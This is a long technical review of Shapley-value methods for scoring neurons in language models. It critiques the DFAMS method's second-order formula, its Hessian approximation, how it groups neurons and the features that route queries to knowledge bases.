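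The average seems the better choice for finding neurons that distinguish one intent from another, because a neuron with the same activation on every query can't distinguish anything. Ghorbani and Zou use it because it keeps the average signal to later layers intact. The replacement can also come from a contrasting input. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does this to divide an attention head's importance among its three input channels, which requires only eight coalitions.

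In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured how much the replacement matters in a real language model, GPT-2-small. They removed attention heads and whole feed-forward layers on the task of working out who receives an object, and searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median part, this constant did 33% as much damage as the average, 18% as much as a value from a random other input, and 11% as much as zero. They attribute the excess damage to "spoofing", where a poorly chosen replacement deletes information and also gives later layers false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. But the choice doesn't always affect the conclusions, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reaches the same ones when it repeats its experiments with averages instead of zeros.

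The axioms also leave open what counts as worth. In the three-neuron example it was a probability, but it could be the logarithm of the probability, which is the usual loss with its sign reversed. It could also be 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which is roughly how accuracy works. The credit for the total gain then divides as follows:

| Worth | Replacement for B | A | B | C |
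|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | zero | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Probability | its average | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Log-probability | zero | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Right or wrong | zero | 17% | 67% | 17% |

C's share is smaller when the measure is the logarithm of the probability, because C helps only when the probability is already 0.5 or more, where the logarithm rises more slowly. A and C tie when the measure is whether the answer is right, since each turns a wrong answer into a right one in only one of the six orders. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes larger disagreements between measures for input features. A feature can have a positive Shapley value for a model's probability and a negative one for its yes-or-no decision, even though the decision depends only on the probability.

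Ghorbani and Zou scored the same image classifier once for accuracy and once for how easily an attacker could fool it while leaving accuracy on normal images low, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3. Worth need not measure performance. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads by the entropy of their attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are. It uses the formula from the example, a head's own term plus half of each pair's. A high score doesn't establish that the head helps the model answer correctly.

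A neuron also has a separate Shapley value for each possible answer. It could have a positive value for the probability of PubMed and a negative one for StatPearls. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that any rule that mixes several outputs when assigning credit breaks at least one of the axioms. A single score for "intent" therefore requires choosing one output, or combining the outputs into one measure before assigning credit.

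### The number of coalitions

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the worth of every coalition. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with a feed-forward width of 18,944, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. Han and colleagues count neurons by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 530,432. These neurons can form $2^{530{,}432}$ coalitions, a number with 159,676 digits. Exact calculation is practical for about 20 players, who form about a million coalitions, while 40 players form about a trillion.

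Permutation sampling avoids most of this work. The formula is an average over orders, so it can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of them. For each sampled order, a program starts with the full network, removes the neurons one by one, and records the change in performance at each step, which gives one measurement per neuron. The estimate is unbiased, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled.

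Even so, a single ordering of Qwen2.5-7B's neurons requires about half a million evaluations, each on a whole set of queries. Most of the values are also too small to measure. If worth is a probability, the total gain can't exceed 1, so by the efficiency axiom the average neuron's value is less than two millionths. If a neuron's contribution typically varied by 0.001 between orderings, estimating its value to within about a millionth would take a million orderings.

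*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, a well-known alternative that treats the Shapley values as unknowns in a regression. It samples coalitions, mostly very small or very large ones, and fits the values whose sums best match the coalitions' worths. This can take thousands of forward passes for a single input even when the players are parts of the input. With neurons as players, there would be 530,432 unknowns, and an ordinary regression needs at least as many coalitions as unknowns.

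### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation needed by looking only for the most important neurons. They mainly studied Inception-v3, an image classifier from the 2010s, and counted 17,216 convolutional filters as its neurons. Each filter detects one pattern anywhere in the image. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its average output. They also made two changes to permutation sampling.

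One change was to abandon each order once accuracy fell below a threshold and count the remaining contributions as zero. The reason was that removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to ruin the classifier, and after that, further removals made hardly any difference. Stopping early avoided about 90% of the evaluations.

The other change came from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines without spending too many coins on the others. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value. To find the top 100 filters, it stops sampling a filter once its interval no longer contains the current 100th-highest value. In a test on SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

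The high scores did identify important filters. Removing the top 10 reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were chosen by conductance, the gradient method from the previous section, it took about twice as many removals to reach chance. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for single classes, leaving out those that mattered for all classes. For the class "Carousel", accuracy fell to 20% without the top 10 filters and 8% without the top 20. Removing the same numbers of filters selected by conductance reduced it only to 64% and 40%.

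This comparison somewhat favours Shapley values, because the test removes filters in the same way as the game that produced the scores. The paper's claim that the two methods need about the same amount of computation is also doubtful. Neuron Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19, both on 100 machines, but the conductance program handled each filter separately. One backward pass covers all the filters, so computing conductance at 50 points on each of 100 images should take only about 5,000 passes. Neuron Shapley used 3,000 removal orders, most of which stopped before 1,500 removals, for a total of several million evaluations on batches of 128 images.

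Some filters had negative values, meaning the network did better without them. Ghorbani and Zou took a version of SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender and removed the filters with the most negative values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) applies the same algorithm to continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The method scores the neurons after each task and freezes the weights of the most important ones. With ImageNet split into ten tasks, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 40.2% for a method that stores 20,000 old examples for review. The model is ResNet-18, another image classifier, and a neuron is again a convolutional filter, so the result gives no direct evidence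 about neurons in language models.

### Larger players in language models

Most researchers who compute Shapley values by removing parts of a language model have used players much larger than neurons. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treated each attention layer and each feed-forward layer as a player, and removed a layer by skipping its addition to the residual stream. In Llama3-8B, the first attention layer and the first two feed-forward layers together accounted for 29% of the total value, and removing one of them could reduce the model to guessing.

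Llama3-8B has 64 such players, still far too many for an exact calculation. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four layers at a time, and only neighbouring ones, which leaves about 250 coalitions to evaluate. They acknowledge that this overestimates the values, since it omits many contributions near zero, but they maintain that the ranking is accurate. The ranking isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal weight, and coalitions with at most four of 64 players missing account for only a sixteenth of the total. The three-neuron example shows that a ranking based on small removals can differ from the Shapley ranking. In their own results, removing a single layer does little harm in most cases, so a model missing five or more layers may well still work.

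In mixture-of-experts models, the players can be smaller units called experts. Each layer has several of these feed-forward networks and a router that chooses which of them to run for each token. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) scored the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. Its method, Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis, is permutation sampling with 1,000 orders. One expert in the first layer stood out on all the tasks. Removing it cut average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the seven others in its layer made little difference.

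Dixit and colleagues then tested the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that they hadn't used for scoring. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%. Removing one high-scoring expert lowered it by about as much, and removing the top 40 left the model unable to solve any problems. A test on new problems is better evidence than a test on the scoring tasks, although the players are still entire networks.

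They also scored actual neurons, but in networks with at most 200 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits. Training with a penalty on large weights made the networks rely on a few neurons, and removing the top 40 of 200 reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, the same removal left accuracy at 50%. They warn that individual values don't show whether two neurons overlap or depend on each other. In the earlier example, A could also have a value of 0.2 if it always added 0.2.

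Developers also use Shapley values to decide which experts to delete. *Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Shapley-MoE, a method that stops early when few experts are left and samples mostly the combinations that the router tends to choose. After Shapley-MoE deleted a quarter of its experts, Qwen2-57B-A14B kept over 96.4% of its average accuracy on tasks given without examples. *SHAPE* (2026) computes "Shapley-style" scores from how often the router selects each combination of experts, without removing any of them, and states that these aren't exact Shapley values.

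The Mixtral experiment gives a rough idea of how long it would take to score every neuron. Its 1,000 orders required about 256,000 evaluations and took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor, or about three seconds per evaluation. At that speed, a single order over the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B would take 18 days, and 1,000 orders would take about 50 years. A smaller model should run faster, and one could score a single layer, which has about as many neurons as Inception-v3 has filters. But stopping early might save little time there, because the attention layers and the other feed-forward layers would keep running. To score all the neurons quickly, one has to replace the real game with an approximation built from gradients, whose Shapley values can be computed with an exact formula, as *One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) shows for a model's weights.

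## Estimating Shapley values from one backward pass

*MODEL SHAPLEY* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the real game with a second-order approximation and derives a formula for the approximation's Shapley values. The players are the individual weights of a language model. One backward pass on a small batch of examples supplies the gradients, and repeating this over many batches makes the scores less noisy. The paper proposes using the scores to guide which weights to fine-tune and which to delete. Four of its five authors also worked on DFAMS, where Yang and colleagues use the method to score neurons.

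### A game with only pairwise interactions

The derivation is easiest to follow for neurons in a single layer, since switching one off doesn't change the activations of the others. Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and gradient $g_i$. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ik}$ is the rate at which neuron $i$'s gradient changes as neuron $k$'s activation changes, and the diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature for neuron $i$ alone.

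Suppose we set the activations of a set of neurons $R$ to zero. A second-order Taylor expansion around the intact model predicts that the loss will rise by

$$L(R \text{ removed}) - L \approx -\sum_{i \in R} g_i a_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{k \in R} H_{ik}\, a_i a_k.$$

Now remove one more neuron, $i$, after the neurons in $R$ have already gone. Subtracting the prediction for $R$ from the prediction for $R$ plus $i$ gives the extra rise:

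$$-g_i a_i + \frac{1}{2} H_{ii} a_i^2 + a_i \sum_{k \in R} H_{ik} a_k.$$

Only the last term depends on which neurons went first. In a random order, any other neuron $k$ goes before $i$ half the time, so on average the last term is half of the sum over all the other neurons. The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i = -g_i a_i + \frac{1}{2} H_{ii} a_i^2 + \frac{1}{2} a_i \sum_{k \neq i} H_{ik} a_k.$$

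Each neuron in a pair gets half of the pair's interaction, $H_{ik} a_i a_k$, and there is no need to enumerate coalitions. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), a method for choosing training data, uses the same symmetry argument with training examples as the players.

For example, take two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 and gradients of −0.3 and −0.1. Let $H_{11} = 0.1$, $H_{22} = 0.2$ and $H_{12} = 0.15$. Removing neuron 1 alone raises the loss by 0.8, with 0.6 from the gradient and 0.2 from the curvature. Removing neuron 2 alone raises it by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Removing both raises it by 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the two separate increases combined, because each neuron matters more once the other is gone. Removing neuron 1 raises the loss by 0.8 if it goes first and 1.1 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.95. For neuron 2 the increases are 0.2 and 0.5, so its Shapley value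 is 0.35. The two values add up to 1.3, the increase from removing both neurons.

Without the Hessian, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.1, which are gradient times activation with the sign reversed. These are also Shapley values, but for a game in which each neuron's effect doesn't depend on which other neurons are on. So a score can be a Shapley value without taking interactions into account.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) had already derived Shapley values from first- and second-order expansions to measure how much each training example contributes to a model. The approximation is safer in that setting because a single training step changes the model's performance only slightly. *One Algorithm, Two Goals* treats small updates to the weights as the players, and proves that the error shrinks with the square of the step size for the first-order version and with the cube for the second-order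 version. Removing a neuron sets its activation all the way to zero, so there is no step size to shrink. The Shapley value also depends on coalitions in which thousands of other neurons are set to zero too.

### The minus signs in the DFAMS formula

In the notation used above, the formula that Yang and colleagues print is

$$\phi_i = -g_i a_i - \frac{1}{2}\, \omega_{ii} H_{ii}\, a_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\, a_i \sum_{k \neq i} \omega_{ik} H_{ik}\, a_k,$$

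where each $\omega$ is a weight. They also mark the gradient and the Hessian with a superscript $\gamma$. The formula has the same three parts as the one derived above, but the two second-order terms have minus signs. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 version agree on this.

Minus signs are correct if one computes the derivatives at the emptied network, with every neuron off. The neurons then switch on instead of off, and turning on a set $S$ lowers the loss by

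$$L(\text{all off}) - L(S \text{ on}) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} g^0_i a_i - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{k \in S} H_{ik}\, a_i a_k,$$

where $g^0_i$ is the gradient at the emptied network. In the two-neuron example, these gradients are −0.65 and −0.60, much steeper than at the intact model. The steeper gradients and the minus signs together lead back to the same Shapley values. Combining the intact model's gradients with the minus signs does not:

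| Where the derivatives come from | Second-order terms | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | plus | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Emptied network | minus | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | left out | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Intact model | minus | 0.25 | −0.15 |

In the last row, neuron 2 appears harmful, and the values add up to 0.1 instead of 1.3. Leaving out the second-order terms would be more accurate than including them with the wrong sign.

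Other papers expand around the empty coalition. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which scores the words of a prompt, expands around an input with every token masked. The second-order terms in *One Algorithm, Two Goals* also have minus signs, which is correct because its players add updates to the model at which it computes the derivatives.

The DFAMS algorithm seems to use the intact model. For each probing query, it computes the loss, backpropagates the gradients, approximates the Hessian and applies the formula, without first switching the neurons off. So if the $\omega$ weights are positive, the second-order terms have the wrong sign.

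The undefined symbols leave some room for a kinder reading. Yang and colleagues describe $\omega$ only as weighting coefficients for a neuron's own contribution and for pairs, and they give no values. Setting them all to 1 produces the expansion around the emptied network, while setting them all to −1 would make the formula correct for the intact model (although −1 would be an odd choice for a weight). They don't define $\gamma$ either. It could mark a point on the line from the emptied network, at 0, to the intact model, at 1. For a quadratic loss, the correct second-order part would then be

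$$-\left(\frac{1}{2} - \gamma\right) a_i \sum_k H_{ik} a_k,$$

which agrees with the printed formula at $\gamma = 0$ and has the opposite sign at $\gamma = 1$. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to decide which of these to use.

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the second-order part vanishes. If the loss is quadratic, one can therefore get the Shapley values by running the model with the layer's activations at half strength, doing one backward pass, and multiplying each gradient by $-a_i$. In the example, the halfway gradients are −0.475 and −0.35, which give 0.95 and 0.35 without computing a Hessian. This method is integrated gradients with a single point in the middle of the path.

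### Parameters or activations

Yang and colleagues write $a_i$ as $\theta_j$. They introduce it as a neuron's activation but call it a parameter in the sentence that leads into the formula. The change could matter because Xu and colleagues' players are parameters.

The first-order term is the same whether it is computed from a neuron's weights or its activations. A neuron's activation multiplies every weight in its output row, so setting the activation to zero on every token has the same effect as setting the whole row to zero. Weight times gradient, summed over the row, also equals activation times gradient, summed over the tokens. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, notes that weight times gradient is the first-order Taylor estimate.

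A weight is the same for every query, so a program can average the gradients over a hundred queries and multiply by the weight once at the end. An activation changes from query to query, so the program has to multiply query by query, or it will pair one query's gradient with another query's activation. The DFAMS algorithm correctly scores each query separately and then averages the scores.

The number of players also differs. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion parameters but only about half a million neurons, so the Hessian is much smaller when the players are neurons.

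### Building the Hessian from gradients

Computing a full Hessian for billions of parameters is out of the question, so Xu and colleagues use "blockwise Fisher information" in its place. The usual version, called the empirical Fisher matrix, multiplies gradients together and averages the products over $n$ examples:

$$\hat{F}_{jk} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{d=1}^{n} g_j^{(d)} g_k^{(d)}.$$

Using the squared gradient avoids computing second derivatives, but it can be far from the exact value. In the ibuprofen query, when the model gives PubMed a probability of $p = 0.25$, the exact second derivative of the loss with respect to PubMed's logit is $p(1-p) = 0.19$. The squared gradient is $(1-p)^2 = 0.56$, three times too large. At a probability of 0.99, the exact value is 0.0099 and the squared gradient is 0.0001, about a hundred times too small. The two would match on average if PubMed were the right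 answer exactly as often as the model predicts. *AIR* reports that the conditions under which the empirical Fisher captures curvature are essentially never met in practice.

A blockwise approximation keeps the interactions within each group of parameters and sets the rest to zero. *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource, Not Scale Alone* (2025) describes blocks that correspond to layers or parts of layers, and calls this reasonable for many transformers. But if the two neurons in the example were in different blocks, $H_{12}$ would count as zero, the values would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the 0.3 that comes from losing both would go to neither neuron.

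Yang and colleagues mention a blockwise approximation of the Hessian without saying that it is a Fisher matrix, although they credit the scoring method to Xu and colleagues. According to their algorithm, the program computes the approximation anew for each probing query. If it does so by multiplying that query's own gradients, the formula becomes much simpler. Let $s_j = -g_j a_j$ be a neuron's first-order score and $T$ the total of these scores in its block. Replacing $H_{jk}$ with $g_j g_k$ gives

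$$\phi_j = s_j \left(1 + \frac{T}{2}\right)$$

with plus signs, and $s_j (1 - T/2)$ with minus signs. Every neuron in the block has its score multiplied by the same number. In the example, $T$ is 0.7, so the values are 0.81 and 0.135 with plus signs, or 0.39 and 0.065 with minus signs. Neuron 1 scores six times as high as neuron 2 in both cases, just as it does with gradient times activation. By the exact Hessian it should score only 2.7 times as high.

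On this reading, the sign problem mostly disappears, but so does the benefit of the second-order terms. Within a block, the ranking on one query matches the ranking by gradient times activation, except that the minus signs reverse it when $T$ is above 2. Averaging the scores over many queries makes a difference only because some queries count more than others. *AI Progress Should Be Measured by Capability-Per-Resource* reaches a similar conclusion from curvature, which it argues often scales all the gradients in a block by about the same amount, so selecting parameters by plain gradients works nearly as well as methods that need more compute. If the program instead averages the gradient products over a batch of queries before applying the formula, the correction can differ from neuron to neuron.

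*One Algorithm, Two Goals* offers some evidence that a curvature term can help. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B for programming, updating only the 5% of weights with the highest scores, then averages the model's programming score with a score for how well it kept its other abilities. Choosing weights by a Fisher-style measure of gradient size gave an average of 45.45, first-order scores gave 46.49, and adding a separate curvature term for each weight gave 47.13. The last gain is small given a spread of about 0.4 between training runs. In a version of the method that also selects the training examples, leaving out the curvature term lowered the average from 47.12 to 44.11.

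However, these players are small weight updates, and the curvature term is a running measure of gradient size taken from the optimizer. Yang and colleagues never ablate the second-order terms, so their results don't show whether those terms improve the selection of neurons.

### Memory and time

For a model with 7 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report that the blockwise approximation reduces the memory for the Hessian from about 196 terabytes to about 28 gigabytes. The first figure is too low by a factor of a million. The full Hessian has 7 billion squared entries, which take up 196 exabytes at four bytes each. Storing one four-byte number per parameter takes 28 gigabytes, the same as storing the gradient. Yang and colleagues give the memory requirement as proportional to $M + d^2$, where $M$ is the number of parameters and $d$ is the size of a block. So 28 gigabytes leaves almost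 nothing for the blocks, which is plausible if they are small and the program handles them one at a time.

The problem is far smaller when the players are neurons. The full Hessian for all the neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, with one activation per neuron, would take about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The Hessian for a single layer's neurons would take 1.4 gigabytes, which fits easily on one graphics card.

The formula uses the Hessian only through the sums $\sum_k H_{ik} a_k$, one for each neuron. Standard software can calculate all of them at once, exactly and without storing the Hessian, by differentiating $\sum_k g_k a_k$ with the activations $a_k$ held constant. This takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses a similar shortcut, multiplying the Hessian by gradients instead of activations. An exact second-order score for the neurons therefore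 seems practical to compute, and it would avoid the questions about the Fisher matrix.

Yang and colleagues ran 500 iterations of the scoring step in 917 seconds on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Backpropagation took 906 seconds and the Hessian took 10. Computing the Hessian exactly would have taken at least as long as backpropagation, so the program must be reusing existing gradients, as the Fisher approximation does. The "one backward pass" is one pass per batch, and the whole procedure runs hundreds of them. It still takes only about 15 minutes, while sampling removal orders would take decades for a model of this size.

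### Where the loss is flat

A second-order approximation can account for overlap between neurons only if the overlap affects the derivatives at the point of expansion. In the saturated pair from earlier, $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ with both activations at 1, the gradients and every entry of the Hessian are zero, so the formula assigns zero to both neurons, while the true Shapley values are 0.5 each. Adding third- or fourth-order terms wouldn't help, because those derivatives are also zero. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo illustrate the same failure of gradient methods with the logical function "$x_1$ or $x_2$".

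One reason to include curvature, which *AIR* also gives, is that a weight with a small gradient can still be important if the loss curves sharply nearby. A real Hessian captures this better than the Fisher approximation, which is built from products of gradients. On a single query, a gradient of zero makes all of its products zero, so the approximation misses any curvature there. Over several queries, it can at least detect a neuron whose gradients are large but cancel out on average.

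Expanding around the emptied network doesn't solve the problem. The slope there is 1 for both neurons and the curvature is zero, so each gets a value of 1 and the total is twice what it should be. Averaging the slopes in the emptied and intact networks gives the correct 0.5, but only by coincidence. If both activations were 2, the true values would still be 0.5, but the average would give 1.

In DFAMS, neurons that duplicate each other's work can therefore both be left off the list, even though an observer could read the answer from either one. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning*, by contrast, finds that exact Shapley values give redundant parameters too much weight because they average over all the orders. It proposes measuring how quickly a parameter's contribution shrinks as others join. The objection is fair when the aim is to delete parameters, since two scores of 0.5 don't show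 that one of the neurons could be removed. It matters less when the aim is to find neurons that carry information about the query.

Integrated gradients would credit both neurons, but using ten points on the path would increase backpropagation time about tenfold, from 906 seconds to two and a half hours.

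## How the neurons tied to a query's intent are selected and read

DFAMS computes its scores once per model to choose the 2,000 neurons it reads on every later query. Yang and colleagues report that adapting the method to a new model takes about 25 minutes, with 15 for computing the scores and 10 for training the small network that chooses a knowledge base, using about 1,000 queries.

### The probing set

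The scores depend on the model's task. If the model just answers "Which album was released by the band Unanimated in 2021?", the loss is on the album's name, and neurons that help recall the name get high scores. Yang and colleagues want the neurons that help choose a knowledge base, so they write separate queries for scoring and put each one in the same prompt. The prompt contains a list of knowledge bases, the query, and an instruction to name the knowledge base the query most likely belongs to, or "others" if none fits. The model has to answer with "Selected Knowledge Base:" followed by the name.

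They avoid ordinary benchmark questions because these mix different user intents and often produce spurious signals. They also keep the probing queries separate from the training and test data, so that the test questions can't influence which neurons are chosen.

The prompt focuses the loss on choosing a source, but neurons that have little to do with intent may also score well. For example, a neuron could score well by helping the model match "album" in the query to "Music_and_Arts" in the list. The paper doesn't specify whether the loss covers the words "Selected Knowledge Base:" as well as the source's name. If it does, neurons that help with the format will also score higher. No probing query has "others" as its label, so neurons don't score higher for helping the model recognize when it needs no documents.

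Yang and colleagues report that models with about 7 billion parameters also do poorly when asked directly to pick a knowledge base, and they use a model ten times as large for their prompting baseline. The smaller model probably assigns a low probability to the right name on many of the probing queries. These queries affect the scores most, because the gradients shrink as the probability of the right name rises. The scores therefore favour neurons that would correct the model's mistakes over those behind its confident correct answers.

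The paper describes the probing set as "a few annotated queries" without giving a number. The algorithm handles one query at a time, so the reported 500 iterations suggest at most 500 queries, or 50 for each of the ten Wikipedia clusters. It's unclear whether another set of queries would select the same neurons. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state that they ran each experiment only once because of limited computing resources. Scoring takes only 15 minutes, so it would be easy to score two halves of the probing set separately and compare the neurons selected.

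### From scores to a list of neurons

The program scores every neuron on each probing query, then averages the scores over the queries. This favours neurons that help a little on every query. Suppose there are ten knowledge bases with the same number of queries each. One neuron is active only on PubMed queries, where it scores 0.6, so its average is 0.06. Another helps the model follow the answer format and scores 0.1 on every query, so its average is 0.1. The second neuron ranks higher, but if its activation is the same whatever the query is about, it can't help tell the knowledge bases apart. Ghorbani and Zou dealt with this in their image classifiers by leaving out filters that mattered for all classes, but the DFAMS algorithm has no such step.

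Next, the program adds up the average scores in each layer to find the layers with the highest totals. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues use layers 26 and 27. These are probably the last two, since one of their figures numbers the model's 28 layers from 0 to 27. Some early layers also have high totals, but Yang and colleagues prefer the late ones because they think these encode knowledge of subject areas. The choice of layers therefore depends partly on their judgement.

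In each of the two layers, the program divides the neurons into groups of 20 neighbours and keeps the 50 groups with the highest scores. This leaves 1,000 of the layer's 18,944 neurons, or about 5%.

### Neighbours in an arbitrary order

The neurons in a feed-forward layer have no natural order. If we swap two neurons by exchanging their columns in the gate and up projections and their rows in the down projection, the layer computes exactly the same function. But the swap can change which neurons DFAMS selects. Take six neurons in groups of two, with the program keeping only the best group:

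| Order of the neurons | First group | Second group | Third group | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | C and D |
| A, C, B, D, E, F | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | A and C |

In the first order, the program leaves out A, the neuron with the highest score. In the second, it selects A because C happens to be next to A.

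With groups of 20, most of the selected neurons may be included only because of their neighbours' scores. If the layer's 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are scattered at random, a group contains about one of them on average. Even the 50 groups with the most would contain only about 170 in total, so more than 800 of the 1,000 selected neurons would be lower-scoring neighbours. The program ranks groups by their scores rather than by this count, so the exact number could differ, but the problem is the same. Averaging over neighbours can reduce noise when neighbours are similar, as with adjacent pixels in an image, but nothing in ordinary training makes adjacent neurons similar, and the paper gives no reason for grouping them.

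*Hedonic Neurons* has a better way to form groups. It uses a branch of game theory in which players have preferences about whom to join, and looks for groups whose removal has a different effect from the sum of the individual removals. In the earlier example with three neurons, removing B or C alone from the full network leads to a drop of 0.3 or 0.2 respectively, but removing both leads to a drop of 0.3 instead of 0.5. This interaction is a reason to group B and C wherever they are in the layer. Another option is to skip the groups and keep the individual neurons with the highest scores, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace circuits using gradient-based attribution.

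Another option would be to choose the neurons that best predict the label, without using attribution. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) mentions supervised methods of isolating groups of neurons from as early as 2018. This seems a natural alternative to test for DFAMS, because the small network only has to identify the knowledge base from the neurons, whether or not the model's own answer depends on them. Label prediction could also find redundant neurons, which the Shapley approximation can miss.

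### What the feature vector records

The program runs the model on each new query and records the output of the up projection for the 2,000 selected neurons at each token. It averages each neuron's values over the tokens and joins the averages from the two layers into one vector. In the earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that about 1,000 of these vectors take up 4 megabytes, which works out to two bytes per number.

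The paper's formula defines a neuron's activation as the value after the nonlinearity, so the program scores one quantity and seems to record another. This difference doesn't affect the scores, because gradient times activation is the same for the up value and the neuron's full output. The second-order terms for neurons in the same layer are also the same, because the output is proportional to the up value when the gate is fixed.

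DFAMS records each neuron's average up value in the feature vector, which can hide differences in the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron's up values at two tokens are 2 and −2. If the gate is open at the first token, with a value of 2.86, and almost closed at the second, with a value of −0.015, the neuron's average output is about 2.9. If the gate values are swapped, the average output is about −2.9. The average up value is 0 in both cases.

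A reasonable argument supports reading the up projection. *LoKI* (2025), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, describes each column of the up projection as a key that detects a pattern in the input, and each row of the down projection as the value that the layer then writes. On this view, each output of the up projection measures how well the input matches the corresponding key. But a gated neuron has a second input direction in its gate projection, which DFAMS does not use. Recording the input to the down projection instead would include both and require a small change to the program.

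Leaving out the gate also makes the features much simpler than the name "dynamic information flow" suggests. The up projection is linear, so averaging its outputs over $n$ tokens is the same as applying it to the average input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t W_{\text{up}} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t\right) W_{\text{up}},$$

where $x_t$ is the normalized residual stream vector at token $t$. In Qwen2.5-7B, this vector has 3,584 entries. The 1,000 features from one layer are therefore 1,000 weighted sums of the entries of a single averaged vector. In effect, the small network is a probe on the residual stream, and the Shapley scores determine which directions it can read. Another 1,000 columns of the same matrix would probably preserve much of the same information, even if someone chose them at random.

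The scores and the features also come from different sets of tokens. Nothing after the last feed-forward layer moves information between tokens, so a neuron in that layer affects only the prediction made at its own token. At "ibuprofen", its activation affects the prediction of the next word in the prompt but not the name of the knowledge base. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient there is exactly zero, and the neuron's whole score comes from the few positions where the model predicts part of the answer. The feature, however, is an average over all tokens. In the second-to-last layer, a neuron at "ibuprofen" can still affect the answer, but only through the last layer's attention.

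If the program also uses the probing prompt for new queries, the average may cover more than 100 tokens, and the final token, just before the answer, would make up less than 1% of it. The tokens before the query would contribute almost the same amount every time, since they can't take in information from later tokens. Reading the neurons only at the final token would match the scores more closely. The average may still work better for routing because it includes information from every word of the query, but then the scores are a weak guide to which neurons to read.

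The method reads the same 2,000 neurons for every query, and only their values change. This is true even though Yang and colleagues hypothesize, in their example with the student and the doctor, that different intents activate different neurons. Because the list is fixed, each position in the vector always refers to the same neuron, and the small network can learn what it means. A fixed list is also hard to avoid, because computing the loss requires the correct label, which a new query doesn't have. The model's own answer could serve as the label, but this would require a backward pass for every query, and if the answer was wrong, the method would select neurons for the wrong label. The drawback of a fixed list is that the vector leaves out a neuron that matters only for an unusual kind of query if the probing set had few queries like it.

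### From the vector to a set of prototypes

The small network, which Yang and colleagues call Align-MLP, has three layers. It takes in the 2,000 numbers and produces a new vector of the same length. Training changes only Align-MLP, not the language model's weights.

The first stage of training uses contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of queries with the same label closer together and the vectors of queries with different labels further apart. For query $i$ in a batch, the loss is

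$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{\exp(r_i \cdot r_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(r_i \cdot r_a / \tau)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the query's new vector, $P(i)$ is the set of other queries in the batch with the same label, and $A(i)$ is the set of all other queries in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07. Suppose a batch contains a PubMed query, one other PubMed query and two StatPearls queries. If the first query's dot product is 0.9 with the other PubMed query and 0.7 and 0.5 with the StatPearls queries, its loss is about 0.06. If the closer StatPearls query were also at 0.9, the loss would be 0.69. The low temperature amplifies small differences, so raising a dot product by 0.1 makes its term about four times as large.

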